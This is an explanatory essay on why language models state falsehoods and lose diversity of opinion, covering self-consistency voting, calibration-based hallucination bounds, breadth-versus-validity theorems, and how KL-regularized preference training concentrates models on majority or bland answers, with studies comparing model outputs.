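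Finally, the loss may apply to the whole set of replies. Suppose it is the sum of the squared differences between the share of replies giving each rating and the share of people who chose it. Always answering 1 then has a loss of 0.515, always answering 3 has a loss of 1.215, and giving replies in the survey's proportions has a loss of 0. The earlier proof does not apply because the loss from mixing answers is no longer the average of the losses from always giving each one.

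Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. When a program chooses replies to maximize expected reward, some fixed choice is always among the best. If it is also penalized for moving away from the original model's distribution, the best policy may have to be random. They show that adding this penalty is equivalent to preparing for the worst error the reward might contain, within a set limit. A random policy limits the damage because it doesn't rely entirely on one reply whose reward may be wrong.

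None of these arguments shows that a random view is better for the person who receives it. That is a separate question, and the answer depends on what people gain or lose from a lottery.

### Voting on questions of fact

A model that works through a problem in writing can reach the same answer by many routes. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. This is minimum Bayes risk decoding with exact match on the answer. The vote adds up the probability of all the routes to an answer, whereas choosing the most likely word at each step follows only one route.

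*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method and tested it with 40 samples per question. All four models were more accurate at arithmetic with it than when they chose the most likely word at each step. For PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

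The right answer can win a vote among a model's samples without a majority, for example when the model is right 30% of the time and its errors are scattered over many different answers. But if the most common answer is wrong, adding votes makes the error more certain. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" because it removes the randomness of sampling but leaves any systematic error in place.

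Adding votes can therefore raise accuracy at first and lower it later. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and is right 90% of the time on half of them and 45% of the time on the rest. One sample per question gives an accuracy of 67.5%. Five votes raise it to 69.9%, mostly because accuracy on the easier questions improves quickly. With more votes, overall accuracy falls toward 50%, as the model becomes almost always right on the easier half and almost always wrong on the harder half. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) studies the exact shape of these curves of accuracy against number of votes, and credits a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues with showing how questions of mixed difficulty produce them.

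*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, on most of the hard science problems tested, a vote over 64 samples from a small model had lower expected accuracy than a single sample. Neither agreement among a few sampled answers nor the model's uncertainty about each word predicted which questions would benefit from voting. Samples can agree on a wrong answer as well as a right one, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that correlated samples can turn extra votes into "a confident shared error".

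On questions where people disagree, such as immigration, some of the variation among a model's samples reflects people's real views. A vote over enough samples would remove that variation and give everyone the model's most common view.

### Why a calibrated model sometimes states falsehoods

The 70/30 calculation assumed a calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) extended this idea to the facts a model writes. Roughly, a model is calibrated if the facts it produces with a certain probability occur about that often in the kind of text it learned from.

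Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. New text will contain some facts of this kind that the training text did not. A classic statistical estimate puts their share at about the proportion of facts in the training data that appear exactly once. A calibrated model must give these unseen facts about the right total probability, but it has no means of telling them from the far more numerous false statements of the same form. Most of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods. In its simplest version, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%

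falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually small. The result assumes error-free training text and that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. It provides no reason for errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about books and articles that the training text mentions many times.

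In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to question-answering models that can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

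Falsehoods are still avoidable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is not calibrated to ordinary text. Post-training can also reduce falsehoods while making the model less calibrated. At least for arbitrary facts, reproducing the full spread of the training text conflicts with stating only truths.

Grading often discourages models from admitting uncertainty. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score. They suggest stating a confidence target t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above t. With t = 0.5, a model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 −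 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points and should answer. With t = 0.9, an error loses 9 points, so the same model expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points and should abstain. Whether a model should abstain therefore depends on the loss, as does the choice of a consensus answer.

### Breadth against falsehood

Related theoretical work studies whether a model can learn to produce every valid string and no invalid ones. It treats a "language" as an infinite set of valid strings. The learner sees examples from an unknown language in a known collection and must produce new strings from that language. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can eventually stop making errors if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be listed one by one. Their method may achieve this by producing a smaller and smaller part of the language.

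In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that this loss of variety cannot be fully eliminated for most collections of languages. Their result covers a large class of generators, including every model that writes one token at a time. They defined breadth as the ability to produce every valid string not yet seen. If no learner can identify the true language in a collection from examples alone, no generator in this class can achieve both breadth and validity. The examples may fit both a narrow language and a wider one that contains it, so a generator must risk either producing invalid strings or omitting valid ones.

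Examples labeled as invalid remove the conflict for every countable collection of languages, because they can rule out languages that are too broad. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a reason to value human feedback in post-training, which trains a model on what not to write.

The theorem requires complete breadth, but later work found that partial breadth is easier to achieve. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that for every countable collection of languages, a generator can become error-free and still cover half of the true language, measured as an average along a fixed ordering of its strings. Half is the best possible guarantee because the generator is not allowed to repeat the examples it is shown, which can make up the other half.

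An average can hide large gaps, such as a neglected topic or style. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, instead measure coverage within every sufficiently large region. When strings are arranged along a single line, one generator can achieve the best possible coverage for every language in the collection at once, but in two or more dimensions, as in the numerical representations language models use, there may be no such generator. Improving coverage for one possible true language can then reduce it for another, so the designer has to decide which possibilities matter most.

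Allowing some errors does not always increase variety either. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a generator keep making errors at a limited rate. It can then handle some collections of languages that no error-free generator can, even if errors make up a vanishing share of its output. But they also construct a collection for which a generator can avoid errors while covering a negligible part of the language, and no error rate, however high, lets it cover more.

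In all these theorems, every string is either valid or invalid. They have little bearing on breadth of opinion, because a model that adds a view such as "immigration should fall" isn't asserting a falsehood. Covering more views can still reduce accuracy when the arguments for a view rest on obscure facts, which a model may invent.

### Where the analogy with images fails

The survey has no single correct rating to recover, whereas a restored image has an original. Error is measured against the rating of a randomly chosen person, so the mean's squared error of 3.6 measures how much people differ from the average, and the sample's 7.2 is the average squared difference between two people picked at random. The sample's error is twice the mean's, but this does not make a sampled opinion twice as false as a compromise. These errors measure harm only if a reply makes people worse off in proportion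 to the square of its distance from their own view. A person who wants to hear an unfamiliar argument may prefer a more distant reply.

Text also has no arithmetic mean. A program can average two pictures pixel by pixel, but it has no comparable way to combine "cut immigration" and "raise it" into a third sentence. Averaging the word probabilities of a model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" gives a model that answers each half the time, so every reply still takes one side. Kalavasis and colleagues found a similar problem in combining the outputs of several generators. Even if most of the outputs are valid, the valid ones may all be different, so a few copies of one invalid string can win the vote. A compromise therefore has to be written as a new text, and someone has to decide what it concedes to each side.

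Words can also do something that a single restored picture cannot, which is to describe the distribution. A model could reply that 45% of respondents are strongly against the proposal, 45% are strongly in favor and 10% are in the middle. The measures of error used so far cannot score this reply, because it is not a point on the scale. The Brier score, which forecasters use, can. It adds up the squared differences between the stated shares and the outcome, counting the rating of the randomly chosen person as 1 and the other ratings as 0. If the model states shares q_k and the true shares are p_k, the expected score is

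Σ (q_k − p_k)² + 1 − Σ p_k²

Lower scores are better, and the true shares give the lowest possible score, 1 − 0.415 = 0.585. Drawing one rating at random and stating it as though everyone held it gives 1.17, exactly twice as much. The factor of two appears again because the list of shares is also a posterior mean, the average of 100 people's answers with each recorded as a 1 in the column for that answer. Unlike the average of many sharp pictures, which is blurry, this average can be written as a sentence anyone can read, though it is only as accurate as the model's knowledge of the shares.

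## How preference training concentrates a model on one answer

Post-training can remove most of the range of views a base model expresses, even when the people who judge its replies are almost evenly divided. This happens mainly because of the math behind the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the judges' tastes and the course of training also contribute.

### From comparisons to scores

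*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's choices between pairs of replies, such as one recommending coffee and one recommending tea. The developer uses these choices to build a reward model, a program that gives any reply a numerical score. Finally, the language model practices writing replies and learns to produce those with high scores.

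To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. It equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A, so an even split gives a gap of zero. If 90% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If 51% prefer A, it is ln(51/49), or about 0.04. If raters' choices follow the model, fitting it to unlimited data recovers the true gaps.

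The same gap of 0.04 can come from two camps of nearly equal size with firm, opposing views, or from people who hardly care either way. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as random variation around one shared scale of quality.

### How 51% becomes 98%

If the last step only maximized the average score, the model would always give A, because the average is highest when every response is the highest-scoring one. Xiao and colleagues use this 51% case to show that a model trained with a perfectly accurate reward model can still ignore the preferences of the other 49%.

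Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which makes it costly to move away from the starting model. Write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of reply y and p(y) for the new one. The training objective is

average score − β × Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ p₀(y))

The sum is the KL divergence of the new model from the starting one. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

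p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute p* into the objective. The objective then equals β × ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from p*, so it is highest when that divergence is zero, which happens only when p equals p*. In other words, training with a KL penalty means imitating a target distribution, namely the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β).

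Here a small β means a weak penalty, but some papers use the inverse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), for example, mostly reports results in terms of λ = 1/β, so a λ of 10 there is a β of 0.1 here.

If the model starts with even odds between A and B, dividing the score gap by β raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, so the trained model's odds of giving A are (51/49)^(1/β). At β = 1 the model gives A 51% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1 it gives A about 60% of the time, and at β = 0.01 about 98%. Switching from an even split to always giving A would raise the average score by 0.02 and add a penalty of 0.69 × β. The penalty is far larger than the gain at β = 1, but it is only 0.007 at β = 0.01.

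If a model starts out giving every answer equal probability, preference training has the same effect on a one-word answer as sampling from the raters' distribution at a temperature of β. But a developer can raise a low sampling temperature again, whereas training changes the probabilities themselves. Undoing a β of 0.01 would take a temperature of 100, which would turn any longer reply into gibberish.

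Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. They note that at β = 0.1, a view that more than 70% of raters prefer ends up with more than 99% of the probability. Such figures warrant caution because, as they also point out, reward models often overfit their training data, which can make the gaps between scores too large. Dividing the scores by a β above 1 would then correct the gaps. β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

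### Why the starting model matters

A β of 1 makes the model match the raters' split only if it starts with even odds. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B, but the starting model gives B only 10% of the time. At β = 1 the trained model gives B about 14% of the time, so it still usually gives the answer that most raters reject. At β = 0.1 it gives B 86% of the time. A β of about 0.16 would produce the raters' 60%, but no single β would match the raters on every question, because the starting split varies.

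In experiments with two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues generated two replies to each question and compared the starting model's probabilities for them. One reply often had nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length explains part of the imbalance, because every extra word multiplies a reply's probability by another number below 1. A view's probability is the sum over the many wordings that express it, so two replies can have very unequal probabilities even if the views they express are about equally probable. The experiment therefore supports the claim about individual replies better than the claim about minority opinions.

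GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined the same target distribution and concluded that loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. Better optimization would not prevent it. For any two replies,

ln(p*(A) ÷ p*(B)) = ln(p₀(A) ÷ p₀(B)) + (r_A − r_B)/β

If two replies start out equally likely, a small difference in score produces a very large difference in probability. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reply that scores 0.1 higher becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

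If the scores are equal, the last term is zero and the starting odds stay the same, whatever the value of β. This is usual in training on checkable problems, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. If a model starts out giving one correct answer nine times as often as another, the optimum keeps that ratio, even with a weaker penalty.

When one answer has a higher score and another has a higher starting probability, β determines which one the trained model prefers. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with an artificial problem in which one good answer scored 0.75 and another, less likely at the start, scored 1. The formula predicts that the preference will flip at a β of about 0.13, and in the experiment it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

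### Does the penalty protect variety?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but the proof shows only that every reply the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, because exp(r/β) is never zero. This is a very weak guarantee. In the 51/49 example, a β of 0.001 leaves B with a probability of about 4 in 10^18, so no user would see it.

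Part of the difficulty is that the penalty has two effects. The negative of the KL divergence can be split into

entropy of p + Σ p(y) × ln p₀(y)

Entropy measures how widely the new model spreads its probability, so the first term rewards variety. The second rewards replies that were already likely under the starting model. Because β scales both terms, a developer who raises it to get more variety also ties the new model more closely to the starting model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) traces mode collapse to this coupling. It proves that RLHF, and a common alternative that learns directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude. It proposes giving each term its own weight.

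Another idea is to reverse the divergence. The standard penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the new model's replies. Forward KL averages over the starting model's replies instead, and becomes very large if the new model almost never gives a reply that the starting model gave often. Textbooks therefore describe forward KL as "mass covering" and reverse KL as "mode seeking". GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition fails here. With a forward penalty the optimum is

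p*(y) = β × p₀(y) ÷ (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than every score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Applying both formulas to the 51/49 example, again from even starting odds, gives these shares for A:

| β | Reverse KL (standard) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 99% |

With a forward KL penalty, the model concentrates more slowly, but the majority answer still gets nearly all the probability once the penalty is weak. Answers with equal scores still keep their starting odds relative to each other.

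The choice of divergence can still matter. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL as a way to preserve variety when training on checkable answers. Dymetman also recommends a different divergence, but uses it to fit the model to a varied target rather than to penalize movement away from the starting model. The table above covers only the penalty.

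### Changing the rewards to keep several answers

The formula for the odds also shows how to keep several good answers. Two replies become equally likely if the difference in their scores exactly offsets the difference in their starting probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues use this in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good reply. Among the good replies in each batch, the program picks the one that the starting model considered most likely, called the anchor z. It then gives every good reply y the new score

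r(z) + β × (ln p₀(z) − ln p₀(y))

Replies below the threshold keep their old scores. Suppose β is 0.1 and two correct answers both score 1, but one starts out nine times as likely as the other. The less likely answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, and the optimal model then gives both answers equally often.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried this on a simple task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. With the usual KL penalty, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers in all but one run, in most cases 1, which the base model had favored. With MARA, the model wrote both numbers nearly equally often in many runs, with no loss of correctness.

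They then trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, on open-ended requests. The table compares MARA with two standard training methods, GRPO and RLOO. The score comes from a second reward model not used in training. The last two columns measure variety, the first by counting distinct kinds of answer and the second by differences in meaning.

| Model | Score | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety of meaning |
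|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The quality scores clearly improved, but the evidence on variety is mixed. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version stands out. Every trained model's answers varied less in meaning than the untrained model's, and MARA did no better on this measure than the standard methods. When GX-Chen and colleagues applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules, the model found somewhat more high-scoring molecules but not a wider range of chemical structures.

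MARA alone would not make a model represent a population. It aims to give all good replies equal probability, so it would not reproduce a 95/5 split between two views if both passed the threshold. Because it equalizes probability across individual texts, a view that people can word in many acceptable ways would also receive more probability than one with few wordings. Matching a population's proportions requires a different target, such as the one behind Xiao and colleagues' preference matching, which a later section covers.

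### Raters' taste for familiar text

So far the scores have reflected only what raters think of the content. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favor text that sounds familiar, which they call typicality bias. The idea draws on psychology, where experiments have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge easily read statements as truer. Since a base model assigns high probability to ordinary text, Zhang and colleagues use its log-probability as a measure of familiarity and write the score as

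r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln p₀(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for all replies to a question. Here r_true is the reply's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". When several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. This sharpens the distribution, as a low temperature does. The bias therefore makes the most familiar reply more likely relative to the others, whereas without it they would all keep their starting odds.

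To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of replies to the same question with equal correctness ratings, the reply to which a base model gave the higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with probabilities from one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 with those from another, GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

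If two equally useful replies start with shares of 60% and 40%, and α is 0.57, then the exponent is 1.57 at β = 1 and the more familiar reply rises to 65%. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and that reply rises to 94%. These figures are only a rough guide to real training, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

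The test shows that raters favor likely text among equally correct replies, but correctness is only part of usefulness. A reply to which a base model assigns high probability may also be clearer or better organized, so a rater may be right to call it more helpful. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect real quality. The sharpening would still occur, because the formula depends only on scores rising with that probability, whatever the reason.

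On a disputed question, this effect could favor the position people have written about most often and in the most standard phrases, even if the raters were evenly split. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which leaves the training unchanged and asks the model for several replies with their probabilities.

### Concentration during training

The formulas above describe where training would end if it worked perfectly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path it takes and blame the goal of maximizing average reward, whatever the penalty. During training a model learns from its own replies, so it gets more practice at the answers it already gives often. In an idealized version of the process, for any two answers i and j,

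rate of change of ln(p_i ÷ p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where a is an answer's reward minus the model's current average reward. If two answers earn the same above-average reward, the more common one grows faster simply because it is more common.

For example, suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 50%, with no KL penalty. The more common answer starts with 60% of the correct replies. If training follows the equation, with all the wrong answers treated as one, this share reaches 73% by the time errors have fallen to 5%, and 83% when they have fallen to 1%. The share grows more slowly as errors disappear, because the reward for a correct answer is then barely above the average. With equal rewards, the collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable can take a very long time in this idealized setting.

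They also built a small grid in which a program could reach one goal by 35 paths and another, with the same reward, by 7. Early in GRPO training, the program reached both goals, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths almost every time. Training may similarly favor one opinion over another if it has many more natural wordings.

Their correction divides each reward by the frequency of that outcome in the current batch, which removes the advantage of being common. With this change, the program kept visiting both goals at similar rates. In three sets of reasoning puzzles with many valid solutions, it also increased the share of solutions that a trained language model could find, from 16% to 44% in the first set, from 32% to 90% in the second and from 10% to 61% in the third. Applying the method to opinions would require a program that recognizes when two differently worded replies express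 the same view.

Sinha and colleagues think a KL penalty opposes collapse without removing its cause. This may help explain the nearly complete collapse in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between them. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the training process must have caused part of the collapse.

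Dymetman gives another reason why training can miss a varied optimum. When replies are either right or wrong, weakening the KL penalty moves the optimum toward the base model with its wrong answers removed and all the variety among its right answers preserved. But a real model may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and repeating one right answer may be much easier. A weak penalty then favors repetition, because even a slight gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety.

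In a toy example of this effect, a model writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The first and last must match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The model sees only the middle symbol when it chooses the last one, so it can follow the rule reliably only by narrowing its choices. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Models of the same type could have come much closer to the varied target, but they would have made more errors.

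### A sharp answer and a hedged one

A collapsed model gives everyone the same answer. It is closer to a program that returns the single most probable image than to one that returns the blurred image with the least average error, because it keeps one possibility instead of combining them all. If raters favored positions on immigration in the proportions of Gallup's June 2024 poll, the average would lie between "cut" and "keep the present level". But a model trained from even starting odds with β = 0.1 would answer "cut" more than 99.9% of the time, and its wording would not reflect the other views.

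The parallel is not exact. An image program of this kind picks the most probable picture given the data, whereas a trained model favors the reply with the best combination of starting probability and score. When the penalty is weak, the choice depends mostly on the score. In preference training, the reward model averages the raters' judgments into one score per reply. The language model then learns to write the highest-scoring replies, without blending their texts.

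Preference training can still produce a hedged answer if hedging earns the highest score. Suppose half the raters favor A over B, half favor B over A, and everyone prefers a noncommittal reply to the opposing view. Suppose also that a fifth of each camp likes the noncommittal reply best. That reply then beats A by 60% to 40%, because all of B's supporters and a fifth of A's choose it, and it beats B by the same margin. Yet only 20% of raters like it best, compared with 40% each for A and B.

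If the starting model hedges 20% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B, training raises the share of hedged answers to 27% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1 the model has also collapsed, but onto a bland reply. If raters dislike evasion, the same training produces a model that takes a side. If they give the highest ratings to replies that explain several positions, it produces a model that gives Overton answers.

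## What trained models say when people disagree

Preference training can teach a model to state a firm opinion, give a bland reply or explain both sides, depending on what the raters reward. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared Meta's Llama 2 Chat with its base model, Llama 2, to see which of these the chat model had learned. Both models had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and are small and old by present standards.

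### From "yes" or "no" to "both"

Lake and colleagues tested models on 434 short yes-or-no questions about controversial topics. They drew five replies per question from each model at a temperature of 0.5 and used GPT-4 to sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The chat model's stance also varied much less between samples.

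| | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 37 | 412 |
| Similarity between samples | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Helpfulness, rated by GPT-4 from 1 to 5 | 2.21 | 4.78 |

The similarity score is the number of word stems that two replies share, divided by the number that appear in either. Longer replies on the same topic tend to share more words, but length probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies averaged only 98 words and had a similarity of 0.45.

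Lake and colleagues then asked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. GPT-4 rated the base model's replies to 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is, on how helpful each was and how much of it the chat model's reply covered. The content the chat model left out came mostly from unhelpful replies. The researchers concluded that post-training had lost little useful content and had moved the variety from separate replies into single ones, a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. The base model could also produce much of the new behavior without further training. When given three example answers in its prompt, it wrote longer, more helpful and more consistent replies.

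The evidence for the shift to "both" is stronger than the evidence that little was lost. GPT-4 is itself post-trained, and it may rate blunt one-sided opinions as unhelpful because its training discouraged them. A reply labeled "both" presents two sides, but it may do so unfairly or leave out a third. For some of the 434 questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, giving two sides equal weight would be false balance.

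### Within replies, between samples and between models

If someone asks two models many times whether immigration should fall, "diversity" can mean the range of views within one reply, the differences between one model's replies, or the differences between the two models' replies. One kind can occur without the others.

| What the two models do | Within a reply | Between samples | Between models |
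|---|---|---|---|
| Both explain each side every time | High | Low | Low |
| Both pick a side at random every time | Low | High | Low |
| One always answers "cut", the other always "raise" | Low | Low | High |
| Both always answer "cut" | Low | Low | Low |

Everyone who asks learns about the dispute in the first row, and nobody does in the last. A measure that compares only samples, or only models, gives both rows the same low score. Llama 2 Chat had moved toward the first row, but most research on narrowing uses measures like these, which can't distinguish the two cases.

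### Where post-training loses variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared samples from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from every stage of training. Olmo 3 has three lines of models. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models went from the base model to reinforcement learning without first learning from example replies or comparisons between replies.

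Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, from mathematics to creative writing and contested values. A program turned each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings. The table shows how much each training stage changed diversity, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

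| Line | Example replies | Comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Preference training can concentrate a model's answers, but the Think line had lost most of its variety before that stage. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to its training examples, about 2.3 million replies from only two other AI models. The Instruct line started from the Think model that had learned from those examples, then trained on replies from a wider range of sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two lines also differed in other ways. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was far less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared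 with 93% for Think.

On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the diversity of the Think line's replies fell by 78%. The model may still have described several positions, because sixteen replies that each explained the same three positions would also have similar embeddings. A program that checked pairs of replies for contradictions found more contradiction than agreement in the finished Think model's replies to these prompts, but not in the Instruct model's. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the Think model was expressing several views or was inconsistent. They also could not tell from their measures which views had disappeared.

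They argue that Lake and colleagues and those who consider the loss harmful are both partly right, and that the balance depends on the task. To separate the removal of bad replies from the narrowing of good ones, they measured diversity again among correct replies only. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained among the correct replies, while in one programming test less than 10% did. But they could do this only for six sets of tasks with checkable answers. Contested topics such as immigration have no such answers, so it remains unclear how much of the loss there came from removing poor replies and how much from removing legitimate views.

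### How alike different models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, drawing 50 replies per request from each model. It measured the similarity of replies by their embeddings, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models returned identical mottos.

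As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues note that replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and often a format. They looked at pairs of replies from 43 of the original project's models that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

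These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average similarities between models. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified different ideas, compared with 61% of same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models therefore do converge, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

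Counting ideas gives a clearer picture than similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 replies to the request "Write a metaphor involving time". About 90% compared time to a river, and the next most common idea, a thief, appeared in fewer than 5%. We don't know whether people's answers would be more varied. People might also choose the river, which is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team had a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set but suspected that most of the entries came from AI.

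They also asked 15 other models for metaphors on 12 topics. Telling the models to avoid the obvious choice cut the most common idea's share of classifiable replies from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

Mottos and metaphors are weak evidence of how models answer when people disagree over values. Two studies that compare models' moral judgments with each other are more relevant. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), frontier models gave the same ethical label 91% of the time on average, slightly more often than human annotators agreed with one another (88%). *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) also reports high overall agreement among five frontier models, with a score of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

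But the five models typically split three to two or four to one on cases that philosophers dispute, such as torturing a suspect to find a ticking bomb or editing genes that children will inherit. Someone who asks a second chatbot such a question has a fair chance of getting a different verdict, which is evidence against applying the "hivemind" description to all questions of value.

Jiang and colleagues also tested programs that score replies, including reward models used in preference training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies. The programs' scores matched the average human rating less well on the replies where raters disagreed most. Part of this drop may be statistical, since correlations weaken when the averages lie close together, but reward models still seem to reflect human opinion less well on replies that divide people.

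### How chatbots compare with a web search

The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reported that information from GPT-5, the most varied of 27 language models, was at least 18.7% less diverse than the results of a Google search. But the paper behind it, by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), says in *What and Whose Knowledge?* that search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5. Search scored 3,110 and GPT-5 scored 2,621, so GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse.

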